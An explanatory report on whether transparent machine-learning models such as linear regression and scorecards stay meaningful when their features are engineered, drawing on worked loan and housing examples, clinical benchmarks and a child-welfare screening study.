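# Is a transparent model meaningful to people who cannot understand its features?

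## What do "transparent model" and "engineered feature" mean?

In machine learning, a transparent model is a predictive model whose workings a person can inspect. Common examples are linear regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and the decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Deep neural networks are the usual counterexample, because they pass inputs through many layers of arithmetic that nobody can follow by hand. Lenders use predictive models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals to estimate the risk of complications after surgery, and child-welfare offices to help decide which reports of abuse to investigate. Transparency is appealing in these settings because the decisions can have serious consequences. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper that promotes explainable systems in industry, expresses the common view that linear regression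 and decision trees are "inherently transparent and understandable by design".

That phrase conflates two properties, since a model can be open to inspection and still mean nothing to the person inspecting it. One common cause is the form of its inputs. Few models use data in its original form. Developers usually convert it into quantities that suit the learning algorithm, a step known as feature engineering, and some of these quantities are unlike anything a borrower or a social worker has dealt with.

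### From a record to a prediction

MIT's *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* uses a dataset on California housing as a teaching example. Each row describes one block of houses, and the task is to predict the median house price on that block. An invented row might list a median income of $50,000, houses that are 30 years old and an inland location. Each of these three items is a feature, which Google's introductory course defines as an input variable. The number of features can range from one in a small project to millions in a large one.

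The developer converts the row before giving it to the model. The model can't do arithmetic on the word "inland", so the developer gives it its own column, with a 1 for inland blocks and a 0 for the rest. The developer may also rescale the numbers. If the average income in the dataset is $40,000 and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is $15,000, subtracting the first and dividing by the second turns $50,000 into 0.67. The age of the houses might become 0.4 in the same way. The record is now the list 0.67, 0.4, 1. These are its model-ready features, the exact values the developer uses to train the model. Developers have a good reason to alter the original values, because models usually predict better from the altered ones, as Google explains in the lesson *Numerical data*.

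A linear model gets from this list to a price by multiplying and adding. The philosopher Tim Räz writes the general form as follows in a study of why simple models are easy to understand, *ML interpretability* (2024):

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

Each X is a feature, each w is the weight on that feature, and β is a constant starting value. Training finds the weights that bring predictions close to the known prices. Suppose training produces a starting value of 200 and weights of 60, 10 and −50, all in thousands of dollars. The prediction for the block is then 200 + (60 × 0.67) + (10 × 0.4) − (50 × 1) = 194.2, or about $194,000.

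Räz lists several reasons why people find such a formula easy to grasp. Each weight shows how strongly its feature counts. The contributions add up, so no feature alters the effect of another, and a given change in a feature has the same effect whatever the starting value. The housing model has all these properties, but a homeowner who reads that the weight on X₁ is 60 learns very little until someone tells her that one unit of X₁ is $15,000 of income. That information doesn't change the model, but it lets her work out that each extra dollar of median income adds four dollars to the predicted price.

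### Three notions of transparency

People often call a model "interpretable" without saying which property they mean. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) sorted the possible meanings, and most later discussion starts from his list. He separated three notions of transparency: one for the whole model, one for its parts and one for the way it learns.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The housing model is easy to simulate because it needs only three multiplications and a sum. A linear model with ten thousand features is not simulatable, which is why Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable. A large enough one may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Trees are a slightly less clear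 case, because a tree can be enormous while the path that any one case takes through it stays short.

A model is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a branch of a decision tree corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton pointed out that this requires "that inputs themselves be individually interpretable", and therefore rules out "some models with highly engineered or anonymous features". He also warned against relying on decomposability blindly, since even a weight on a familiar feature can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

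Algorithmic transparency, the last of the three, is about how a model is trained. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single best solution, and in 2016 Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks. The guarantee is reassuring to somebody who has to retrain the model on new data, but it does not help a reader understand what X₁ stands for.

The housing model shows that a model can meet some of these notions of transparency without meeting the others. Suppose the developer publishes every weight but labels the columns x1, x2 and x3 and gives no key. Anyone could still calculate the 194.2 by hand, and the guarantees about training would still hold. But the model would no longer be decomposable, and readers couldn't tell why it values the block at $194,000. MIT's lecture gives a less artificial example, a decision tree for the same housing data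 whose questions are about mathematical combinations of the original columns. A reader can follow every branch without learning anything about house prices.

Lipton argued that linear models, though commonly considered easier to understand than deep networks, may have inputs that are harder to understand. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed data, while linear models often need heavily engineered features to predict as well. In his own work on clinical records, linear models could approach a neural network's accuracy only by losing decomposability.

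Räz accepts the substance of this but thinks it belongs to a different topic. He argues that engineered features affect how well people understand the world *with* a model, whereas interpretability is about understanding *of* the model, meaning the function from inputs to outputs. This seems to imply that the housing model with the unlabelled columns is as interpretable as the original, and a mathematician might well agree. But Räz defends his notion partly on the grounds that people whom a model is used to judge need to know what it predicts before they can challenge it. A homeowner who cannot tell which number is her income would struggle to use the shape of the function for this purpose.

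Lipton distinguished all three notions from post-hoc explanation, which accounts for a prediction after it is made and is separate from the model's own calculation. A feature attribution gives each feature a share of the prediction, and SHAP, a method based on game theory, is the best-known way to compute one. A counterfactual explanation states what would have to be different for the outcome to change. Other explanations point to similar past cases, such as earlier tumours that resemble the one being examined. These explanations can be useful even when a model is transparent in none of the three senses. They can also be plausible but wrong, and Lipton compared them to the reasons people give for hiring and admissions decisions, where references to "leadership" have sometimes concealed discrimination.

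By default, a post-hoc explanation does not solve the problem of strange inputs. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, observe that explanations normally use the model's own features, and conclude that models are "only as interpretable as their features". For the housing block, SHAP would credit the first feature with +40.2. If that feature is labelled x1, the homeowner now has a second number she cannot interpret.

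### Open to inspection, or understood

The word "transparency" is also ambiguous. Lipton used it for a kind of understanding, but many writers mean only that information about the model is available. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey on large language models, counts a model as transparent if its architecture and parameters are public. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) likewise defines transparency as access to a system's internals, and interpretability as what the end-user understands. The paper prefers transparency as a standard because, of the two, only transparency can be measured objectively. It is indeed easier to check whether a company has published its weights than whether anybody understood them, which requires asking people.

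A model is *formally transparent* if people can inspect its inputs, weights and calculations, whether or not anyone can make sense of them. It is *intelligible* to an audience if that audience can understand the model, or an explanation of it, well enough to use it for a given task. The unlabelled housing model is formally transparent but unintelligible to nearly everybody.

Researchers have described this gap under different names. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, call it "unintelligible transparency". Their example is a linear model with only a few weights, trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model has computed to summarise a text or an image. They write that reasoning about the weights doesn't help much, because the numbers being weighted mean nothing to the reader. In physics, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith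 and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, describe models they consider relatively common and call "interpretable but not explainable", meaning that scientists can follow the structure but cannot connect it to anything they know about the physical world.

Readers need background knowledge to make sense of a transparent model. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as a process in which somebody reasons about transparent information using background knowledge. To understand even a modest linear model, the reader has to know what a coefficient is, what happens when two features are correlated, why the features need a common scale, and enough about the subject to recognise the features. Sokol and Flach also quote an earlier definition of interpretability,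 from Papenmeier and colleagues, as "the extent to which transparency is meaningful to a human".

*A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, by Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, recounts a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them. One of the models consisted of readable rules, and the researchers saw in them that asthma appeared to *lower* the risk. This was because hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well. The researchers caught the error because the rule contained the word "asthma" and they knew what asthma does to the lungs. If the rule had instead referred to a column called x12, it would have been just as easy to inspect, but they would probably have missed the error.

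The task matters as well as the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that the explanation people need depends on how much time they have, how expert they are and whether they care about one decision or the general pattern. A doctor at the bedside has only moments to read an explanation, while a scientist with a large dataset may be willing to spend hours. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, go further and deny that intelligibility is a property of a model in isolation. On their account, it is valuable only so far as it helps people reach their goals, so someone who cares only about accuracy may have no use for it. Nobody has yet turned this dependence on the reader into an agreed formal test. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) writes the requirement as a condition that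 a model be "interpretable" for a particular entity h, but describes the formal meaning of "interpretable" as an open question.

### Five audiences

If intelligibility depends on the reader, it helps to know who the readers are. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) named four groups: developers, theorists, ethicists and users. The users were a very broad group, which for an insurer included the clerk who operates the system, the company's director and the customer who wants a policy. Zytek and colleagues adapted the list and divided users into those who make decisions with a model and those affected by the decisions.

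| Audience | Who they are | What they typically want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | People who build, train and deploy the model | How the model uses its features, and how to make it perform better |
| Theorists | Researchers who study learning methods in general | How models of this kind work inside |
| Ethicists | Policymakers, social scientists, computer scientists and others concerned with fairness and accountability | Whether the system treats people fairly, and who answers for it |
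| Decision makers | People who use predictions in their work, usually without training in machine learning | Whether to act on this prediction, and how |
| Impacted users | People whom the decisions affect, who often lack expertise in both machine learning and the field concerned | Why the outcome was what it was, and how to argue against it |

Zytek and colleagues worked with a linear regression that uses more than 400 features to give reports of possible child abuse a risk score from 1 to 20. A developer who suspects a fault in the scaling step needs to see the scaled numbers. A social worker deciding whether to open an investigation wants to know what in the family's history raised the score, which the scaled numbers don't show. In general, developers and theorists want the model-ready features, while decision makers, impacted users and some ethicists need features in more familiar terms.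 The evidence for this comes from the team's own projects in five fields, mostly with decision makers and a few ethicists, so the claim about impacted users is partly guesswork.

Zhou and Danks offer a reason to think that the guess is right. People affected by a decision cannot change the model; at most they can change its inputs. They need to know how a different input would have changed the result, which is of little use if they do not recognise the input. A counterfactual explanation may therefore be best for a rejected loan applicant but, as Wortman Vaughan and Wallach note, much less helpful to a data scientist looking for a bug. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the rigorous documentation regulators and auditors ask for can conflict with the simplicity end-users want.

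The question of whether a transparent model is meaningful must therefore specify an audience and a task. The full question is whether that audience can use the model's inputs, weights and calculations for that task when all of them are public but the features are in a form the audience does not recognise, and, if not, what would have to change.

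## How does feature engineering make a disclosed model unreadable?

Suppose a lender publishes its entire model for predicting whether borrowers will default. The model is a logistic regression, the usual linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. Like the housing model, it produces a weighted sum. Here the sum is the log-odds of default, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. One applicant owes $1,500 on a credit card with a $3,000 limit and earns $2,000 a month.

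The developer turns these facts into two model-ready features. Card use is 1,500 / 3,000 = 0.50. Borrowers in the training data average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the standardised value, u, is +1.0. For income, the developer first takes the natural logarithm, which is 7.6. The logarithms average 8.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so v is about −0.8. Training has produced a starting value of −2.0 and weights of +0.7 on u and −0.5 on v:

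log-odds = −2.0 + (0.7 × 1.0) + (−0.5 × −0.8) = −0.9

This corresponds to a probability of default of 1 / (1 + e^0.9), or about 29%.

The applicant can learn something useful from this model if the lender also publishes the averages and standard deviations. One unit of u is 20% of her limit, or $600, so paying off $600 would lower the log-odds by 0.7 and bring the predicted probability down to about 17%. Doubling her income would have almost the same effect, because the arithmetic on v halves the odds of default whenever income doubles.

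Now suppose the developer adds one more step, principal component analysis, which replaces correlated features with uncorrelated mixtures of them. For two standardised features the mixtures are always the same:

p = (u + v) / √2  and  q = (u − v) / √2

The weights become 0.141 on p and 0.849 on q. For this applicant, p is 0.141 and q is 1.273, so the log-odds are −2.0 + 0.02 + 1.08 = −0.9. Her prediction is the same as before, and so is every other borrower's. The formula is still linear and takes a minute to compute with a calculator, but no applicant could say what p or q is.

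Explanations of the prediction change too. In the first version, a feature attribution would assign +0.7 to card use and +0.4 to income, compared with an average borrower. In the second, it would assign +0.02 to p and +1.08 to q. The applicant would learn that q is nearly the whole reason for her score, but she has no way to act on q alone. Paying off $600 would lower q from 1.273 to 0.566, but it would also lower p from 0.141 to −0.566.

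### What the common transformations hide

Scaling hides a feature's unit and the average it is compared with. The applicant's half-used card would be −0.5 instead of +1.0 at a lender whose customers use 60% of their limits on average, with the same spread. Zytek and colleagues write that standardised features are "almost never interpretable".

Logarithms hide how much a given amount of money matters. An extra $500 a month lowers this applicant's log-odds by 0.22, but it lowers the log-odds of someone earning $8,000 a month by only 0.06. A feature transformed this way may still have a label made of ordinary words. Zytek and colleagues give the example of log(humidity), which people can read without being able to reason about it.

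One-hot encoding gives each possible answer to a question its own column of ones and zeros, as with the "inland" column in the housing data. If a form offers four kinds of housing, three of the four housing columns in an applicant's record describe housing she doesn't have. The child-welfare screeners who worked with Zytek's team had to make sense of features such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The same fact can also appear twice in an explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a non-smoker whose low predicted risk of lung cancer appears to have two causes, "smoker=no" being 1 and "smoker=yes" being 0.

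Binning replaces a number with the range it falls in. The ranges may be familiar, such as infant, toddler and teenager, but developers often set them by a statistical rule. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) includes a logistic regression that treats a creatinine result in the 70th to 80th percentile as one feature and a result in the 90th to 100th as another. A doctor would recognise the creatinine level but probably not its percentile in the training data. The choice of ranges also affects how important a feature looks. When Hwang and colleagues retrained a model with age divided into fewer and fewer ranges, the average SHAP value of age fell, and for some people age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of features.

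Imputation fills gaps in the data. If the applicant leaves her income blank, the developer might insert the median, and the model will process it as if she had reported it. In a project on satellite monitoring, Zytek and colleagues found that imputed values confused the engineers when the display did not label them as imputed.

Ratios and interactions combine features, which makes it hard to tell which feature is responsible for the value. Card use of 0.50 could mean $1,500 of $3,000 or $15,000 of $30,000. The applicant could lower hers to 0.30 without repaying anything by persuading the bank to raise her limit to $5,000. Lipton mentions this as a way borrowers game credit scores. An interaction is usually a product of two features, and its value is even harder to trace back to them. This applicant's u × v is −0.8, but so is that of someone with nearly opposite finances, who earns about $4,450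 and uses a tenth of her limit.

Aggregates over time reduce a history to a few numbers. The surgeons in one of Zytek's projects found a patient's average pulse less useful than the pulse signal itself. An aggregate's label may also be ambiguous. For example, "test grade over time" might mean the slope of a trend line or the difference between the latest grade and the average.

Target encoding replaces a category with the average outcome among people in that category. If 12% of past borrowers in a loan applicant's postcode defaulted, her postcode becomes 0.12. Her postcode can't be read from that number, which measures how often other people in her area defaulted.

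Developers use hashing when a category has too many values to give each its own column. A formula assigns each value, effectively arbitrarily, to one of a fixed number of columns, so ten thousand employers might share 500 columns. A bakery and a law firm could both land in column 212, and a published weight on that column would apply to the employees of both. Even the developer couldn't tell from the column alone where an applicant works.

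Each principal component is typically a weighted sum of all the original features. With two features, an economist might still guess that q is something like financial strain, but a sum of 400 terms is harder to interpret.

The transformations differ in how much information they lose. A reader who knows the average and the standard deviation can reverse scaling exactly, and logarithms and one-hot columns are also reversible. But no reader can recover the employer from column 212 or the hourly pulse from its mean. Developers also apply several transformations in a row. A bank might average a customer's card use over a year, take the logarithm, standardise it and combine it with other features into principal components. Each step would be simple for someone who knew about all the others.

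The gain in accuracy is sometimes small. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that engineered features for predicting defaults among American Express customers. Over 53 rounds, the agent increased the number of features from 1,097 to 1,734, and the score rose from 0.7951 to 0.7981 on the task's own scale. In one round, it added the slope of a trend line for every numeric column in the data.

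### Weight of evidence, and the way back to points

Credit scoring has a transformation of its own, weight of evidence, which combines binning with a kind of target encoding. *Learning Latent Representations of Bank Customers With The Variational Autoencoder* (2019) calls it the standard in credit scoring models and traces it to a 1950 book by I. J. Good. It is one reason why, as *A Vertical Federated Learning Method for Interpretable Scorecard* (2020) puts it, scorecard variables are "seldom represented in their original form". The developer divides a feature into bins and replaces each bin with

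WoE = ln (share of all repaying borrowers who are in the bin / share of all defaulting borrowers who are in the bin)

A bin with a weight of evidence of zero has the average risk of the whole population, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) explains. With the fraction written this way, positive values mean lower risk. The transformation suits logistic regression because it puts every feature on the log-odds scale, on which the model adds up the features' contributions.

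*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) describes two scorecards built from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. In a first division of the training data, the lowest bin for monthly income ran from 0 to 2,692. It held 13.1% of the borrowers who repaid and 17.6% of those who defaulted, so its weight of evidence was ln(0.131 / 0.176), or about −0.30. After adjustment by hand, the lowest bin ran to 3,000 and its value was −0.334. If a lender published the model in this form, the applicant's income of $2,000 would appear as −0.334.

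Lenders have a routine way to turn such numbers into something readable. They choose how many points should double the odds of repayment, and Poretschkin chose 20. Each bin then earns

points = WoE × weight in the regression × (20 / ln 2)

The last factor is about 28.9. A regression weight of 0.35 reproduces Poretschkin's points for income: −0.334 × 0.35 × 28.9 is −3.4, which rounds to −3. The hand-made scorecard gives these points for the two features in the loan example:

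| Card use | Points | Monthly income | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | +26 | Not stated | +2 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | +16 | Up to 3,000 | −3 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0 | 3,000 to 5,000 | −2 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | −15 | 5,000 to 7,000 | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | −27 | 7,000 to 10,000 | +2 |
| | | 10,000 or more | +5 |

The applicant gets 0 points for card use and −3 for income, and she can now see two things that the weights of evidence hid. She would gain 16 points by paying off $600, which would take her card use to 0.30, but none by paying off $599. She would also have scored five points more if she had left the income box empty. Borrowers with no stated income defaulted slightly less often than average in this dataset (5.5% against 6.7%), so the points follow from the data, but an applicant or a regulator might well ask whether the rule is sensible.

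The conversion works because every weight of evidence comes from one range of one familiar feature. A table of points for q would have the same layout but help nobody. The lender must also disclose the ranges, because the regression weights are only part of the model. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls binning "an integral part of the model", since a scorecard cannot process a new applicant without it.

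Poretschkin's second scorecard used statistical binning, in which an algorithm chose the ranges for income, with boundaries at 3,332.5, 3,920.5, 4,621.5 and so on. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The algorithm's scorecard reached 0.852 and the hand-made one 0.850, so using round numbers reduced accuracy very little, at least on this dataset.

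### Why simple models need complicated inputs

A linear model gives each input a fixed effect, so a developer who picks one for its transparency must build any curve, threshold or interaction into the features beforehand. The loan model does this by taking the logarithm of income. A neural network could take the figure of $2,000 and learn the curve from the data. This is why Lipton claims that linear models often match deep networks only by giving up decomposability.

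Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) give a medical example in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*. When nobody records a patient's heart rate in a given hour, the developer can enter a zero and add an indicator, a second feature that equals 1 when the reading is missing. In a linear model, the indicator adds its weight, θ, to the output when it equals 1. If the weight on heart rate is w, this is the same as filling every gap with a heart rate of θ/w, regardless of the circumstances. A recurrent neural network, which processes the record hour by hour, could learn that a gap means something different when the patient has gone for a walk than it does in an emergency. The developer has to calculate further features from the pattern of gaps to give a linear model even part of this information.

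Lipton cites the experiment in that paper to support his claim. It used records of 10,401 stays in the paediatric intensive care unit of Children's Hospital Los Angeles to predict which of 128 diagnoses each patient had. The records included 13 measurements, such as blood pressure and urine output. The researchers compared logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was a leading method at the time. They trained each model on 80% of the stays, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 10%.

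The first two models can't take records of varying length, so the researchers gave them two fixed-length versions. One was lightly processed and had 936 numbers, made up of hourly values and missing-data indicators from the beginning, middle and end of the stay. The other was hand-engineered and had 1,040 features. For each measurement in each of four time windows, it included 12 summaries, such as the maximum, the median and the slope of a fitted line, and 8 features describing when staff had taken the measurement. The AUCs below pool the predictions for all the diagnoses. Guessing from how common each diagnosis is would score 0.713.

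| Model | Lightly processed data | Hand-engineered features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.824 | 0.847 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.842 | 0.867 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | Not tested |

Feature engineering closed a little under half of the gap between logistic regression and the LSTM. Only the multilayer perceptron, which isn't transparent, came close to the LSTM. Lipton describes the linear model as approaching the recurrent network, which if anything overstates how close it came.

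It is less clear how much readability the linear model lost. The two versions of the data were similar in size, so any loss came mainly from numbers that were harder to understand. Any nurse would understand a patient's highest heart rate in the last 12 hours. Fewer would understand the standard deviation of the missing-data indicator. It is highest when staff took a reading in exactly half of the hours, and equally low for patients they measured every hour and patients they never measured. Lipton and colleagues tried to keep the features simple and intuitive, but they tested the models' accuracy but not whether clinicians could understand the features. They asked whether the loss of intelligibility "undermines the linear model's chief advantage".

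### Later comparisons

Later results are mixed. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) compared linear models on 714 engineered features with LSTMs, using data from 42,276 intensive care stays. The LSTMs did better on all four tasks, although for three of the six networks the advantage in predicting deaths was not statistically significant. The researchers expected linear models to improve with "more complex feature engineering", which Lipton argued makes such models harder to interpret.

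Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data*, provide the best counterexample. They designed summaries that resemble the way clinicians talk, such as "falling mean arterial pressure", and learned the thresholds and the number of hours to look back during training. A logistic regression on these summaries predicted in-hospital deaths about as well as deep networks did. This was a single task with 11,035 patients, and some of the summaries, such as the variance of the missing-data indicator, were no more natural than those of 2016. Still, the result suggests that people can design engineered features that are both readable and competitive.

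The answer also depends on what the model has to predict. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) lists results from EHRSHOT, a public benchmark of hospital records. For outcomes such as readmission and long stays, a pretrained neural network had an average AUC of 0.824, compared with 0.719 for logistic regression. For new diagnoses, logistic regression did better, with 0.749 against 0.707. On the same benchmark, *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) counted how often each of 388 groups of diagnoses and drugs, such as beta blockers, appeared in a patient's record in the past year and before that. In the main comparison, models using these counts had the highest AUC on five of eight tasks, and a system of large language models had the highest on the other three. A clinician could read every one of these counts, but nobody could follow by hand the models that used them, which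 were an ensemble of decision trees and a pretrained network.

Larger networks may be gaining an advantage over tree-based models. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), a network with 2.4 billion parameters predicted liver cancer with an AUC of 0.931, against 0.743 for the better of two tree-based models. For breast cancer the gap was much smaller, 0.933 against 0.899.

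Banks are running similar comparisons. *EventGPT* (Burakov, 2026) trained a network on the raw sequence of customers' transactions and locations, then used its embeddings to predict which customers would take up a bank product. The embeddings had an average AUC of 0.787, while 114 hand-made features, such as counts, sums and times since the last transaction, reached 0.808. Combining the rankings from the two approaches, along with some simpler data, added another 0.014 to 0.017. In a model for predicting credit defaults, *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) trained a network on raw transactions and could then drop 90% of the hand-made transaction features that the network had made redundant, without losing accuracy. The remaining inputs are easier to recognise, since a customer knows what a card payment is, but the network computes latent features from them that have no definition the bank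 could publish.

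## What makes a feature understandable to one reader and not to another?

Even experts differ in the features they find useful. The clinicians who preferred a patient's pulse signal to its average wanted more detail. Zewe (2022) reports in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* that researchers who studied online courses wanted less. They wanted related counts grouped under a word they already used, such as "participation", instead of seeing how many posts a student had written on the discussion forum.

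Zytek and colleagues concluded from cases like these that "interpretable" is too vague to describe features. They replaced it with ten properties that a feature can have.

### Ten properties

Many of the examples below come from an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed.

| Property | Meaning | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words or codes the reader knows | Mother is missing date of birth | M_miss_DOB |
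| Human-worded | Uses the phrasing most natural to the reader | Gender: male | Gender is male: TRUE |
| Understandable | Refers to a real-world quantity the reader can reason about | Horsepower | Normalised horsepower |
| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it is related to the outcome | Horsepower | Colour of the car |
| Abstract concept | Combines several features into an idea the reader uses | Participation in a course | Hours of video watched |
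| Trackable | The reader can trace the value to the original data | Average heart rate, shown with the readings | An imputed heart rate with no label |
| Simulatable | The reader knows enough to recompute the value | Total miles travelled per year | Yearly miles travelled (a total or an average?) |
| Predictive | Correlates with the outcome | Horsepower | Colour of the car |
| Model-compatible | The model can process it without an error | Colour is blue: 1 or 0 | Colour: blue |
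| Model-ready | Has the exact form used in training | Normalised horsepower | Horsepower |

"Simulatable" describes a single feature here, whereas Lipton applied the word to a whole model. A simulatable feature is always trackable, a human-worded one is always readable, and a model-ready one is always model-compatible. Otherwise, a feature can usually have one property without another. A car's colour would be predictive but not meaningful if the fastest cars in the data happened to be red. Normalised horsepower is meaningful because everybody can see why power matters, but few people could say whether a value of 0.67 is high.

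The first three properties in the table matter most to decision makers, impacted users and some ethicists, and the last three matter most to developers and theorists. The other four can help everyone. A developer looking for a bug has as much reason as a doctor to trace a value to its source, and models that use only meaningful features may work better on new data.

Needs also vary within an audience. The child-welfare screeners trusted their own way of deciding and wanted to use the model to catch things they had missed, so they had little use for a feature that seemed irrelevant. Zytek and colleagues suggest that people who use a model to learn about an unfamiliar field might be content with features they understand but would never have thought of.

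Abstract concepts make features easier to read but harder to check. In the car example, a "quality" score calculated from other features is readable, understandable, meaningful and predictive, but a reader can't trace it to any record or recompute it. Zytek and colleagues imagine a dishonest developer who exploits this by including race in a feature called "socioeconomic factors", to hide that the model raises the predicted risk of reoffending for Black defendants.

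They drew up their own list partly because they found little earlier work to draw on. They searched 19 leading journals and conferences in machine learning and neighbouring fields and found 106 papers since 2015 that mentioned "interpretable features" or an equivalent phrase, compared with 13,104 that mentioned machine learning and features of any kind. Although 49 of the 106 proposed a way to produce interpretable features, only 30 gave any definition of the term. Seven of the 30 counted features as interpretable if people had selected or designed them, or if they resembled features that people had selected. All of the features in the child-welfare model would count as interpretable under that definition.

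Only one paper measured with users how interpretable features are. Yadav and colleagues gave 35 people the definition and formula of each feature and asked them to calculate its value for new data. This tests simulatability, and a loan applicant could pass it even for the principal component q.

The search would have missed papers that discussed the problem in different terms, as well as work in fields such as psychology and credit scoring.

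### The child-welfare screeners

Many of the taxonomy's examples come from a project that Zytek, Liu and colleagues described in *Sibyl* (2021). They spent a year working with 19 social workers and supervisors who screen reports of suspected child abuse in a Colorado county. Screeners may leave a child in danger if they dismiss a true report, and can do lasting harm to a family if they pursue a false one. In 2018, American agencies received 4.3 million reports, investigated 56% of them, and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of the cases they investigated.

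The county's risk score came from a lasso regression, a type of linear regression whose training pushes many weights to zero. Its 461 features included the ages of the child and parents, past reports and past court cases. The score reflected the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

Screeners normally work in teams and spend five to ten minutes on a case. They list the "risk factors" and "protective factors" and weigh them against each other. When the researchers gave three teams past cases with the model's score, the teams tended to disregard the score when it conflicted with their own view. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it properly.

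The researchers then built Sibyl, a tool for explaining the score. Its main page listed the SHAP contribution of each feature, with a red bar if the feature raised the score and a blue bar if it lowered it. The researchers called the features "factors", the screeners' word, and avoided the phrase "positive contribution" because a higher risk score is bad news to a screener. Other pages let the user change a value and see the new score, showed which features had the most influence on the model's scores overall, or gave the typical values for children with a particular score. The researchers had also designed a page of similar past cases, but left it out of the trial after screeners warned that it could lead to biased decisions.

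Thirteen screeners and 12 non-experts tried the tool. The non-experts were data scientists and social scientists with no experience of screening. Participants each read up to seven real reports with the names changed. To protect privacy, a program generated the accompanying data about each family to resemble the county's records. Participants decided whether to investigate, then answered questions about the explanations and their trust in the model. The percentages below are shares of the 73 case analyses by screeners and the 75 by non-experts.

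| | Screeners | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Found the list of contributions helpful | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Found the page for changing values helpful | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Found the page of typical values helpful | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Found the page on general importance helpful | 0% | 0% |
| Relied on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" | 15.6% | 46.4% |

Participants wanted to know which features had affected the score, but the features often puzzled them. The tool listed every feature, including the many with zero or near-zero weight. Age appeared both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no questions about age groups, so one version could contribute a lot to the score while another contributed nothing. Some true-or-false features were awkward to read, such as "child has siblings: FALSE". The researchers dealt with these problems by changing the display, without altering the model. The revised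 tool showed ten factors by default, merged the different versions of age, and reworded the siblings feature as "child does not have siblings".

Better wording could not help with features that seemed to have nothing to do with abuse, such as those about food aid. One participant saw that missing dates of birth for both parents had considerably lowered a child's risk score, "which I can't imagine is protective". She understood what the feature meant but couldn't see why it should matter. One possible reason, which the researchers do not discuss, is that agencies have fuller records on families they have dealt with before, so a missing date of birth may indicate a family with no history of reports. If so, the feature reflects the agency's files more than it reflects the parents. A screener could only guess at this, so she couldn't tell whether she had found an error in the model or a useful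 pattern.

In their later paper, Zytek and colleagues wrote that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. The counts in their earlier study do not quite establish this. In that study, they classified 12 reasons that screeners gave for having little trust in a prediction. Three were that the model did not account for an important fact, three that the score seemed wrong, two were about how much weight the model gave to certain factors, two were requests for more information, and two were about confusing information. One of the confused screeners had noticed that the tool contradicted the written report, possibly because the family data was synthetic. The most common reason for trusting a prediction, with 10 of 41 mentions, was that the score matched the screener's intuition.

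The claim about features therefore rests mainly on comments and on how long the researchers had known the screeners. The researchers gave everyone the same features and reworded them only afterwards, so we can't tell from the study whether the new wording was easier to understand. A controlled experiment would have to give different wordings to different people.

The study did not measure whether the tool improved decisions. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial in child protection in which workers saw risk scores for some families but not others. That design can measure the effect of showing workers a score, but not the effect of describing its features differently.

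### When readers want the records

Experts in some of the team's other projects were more interested in the data behind the features than in better wording. One group was security analysts looking for infected computers. Some malicious software uses a formula to generate a long list of domain names. The attacker uses the same formula and registers one of the names, and the infected computer tries each name until it reaches the registered one. The model used signs of this as features, such as a large number of failed lookups or random-looking names. An analyst could understand both features, but to decide whether the alarm was real, she had to examine the names the computer had looked up, which were in the network's logs.

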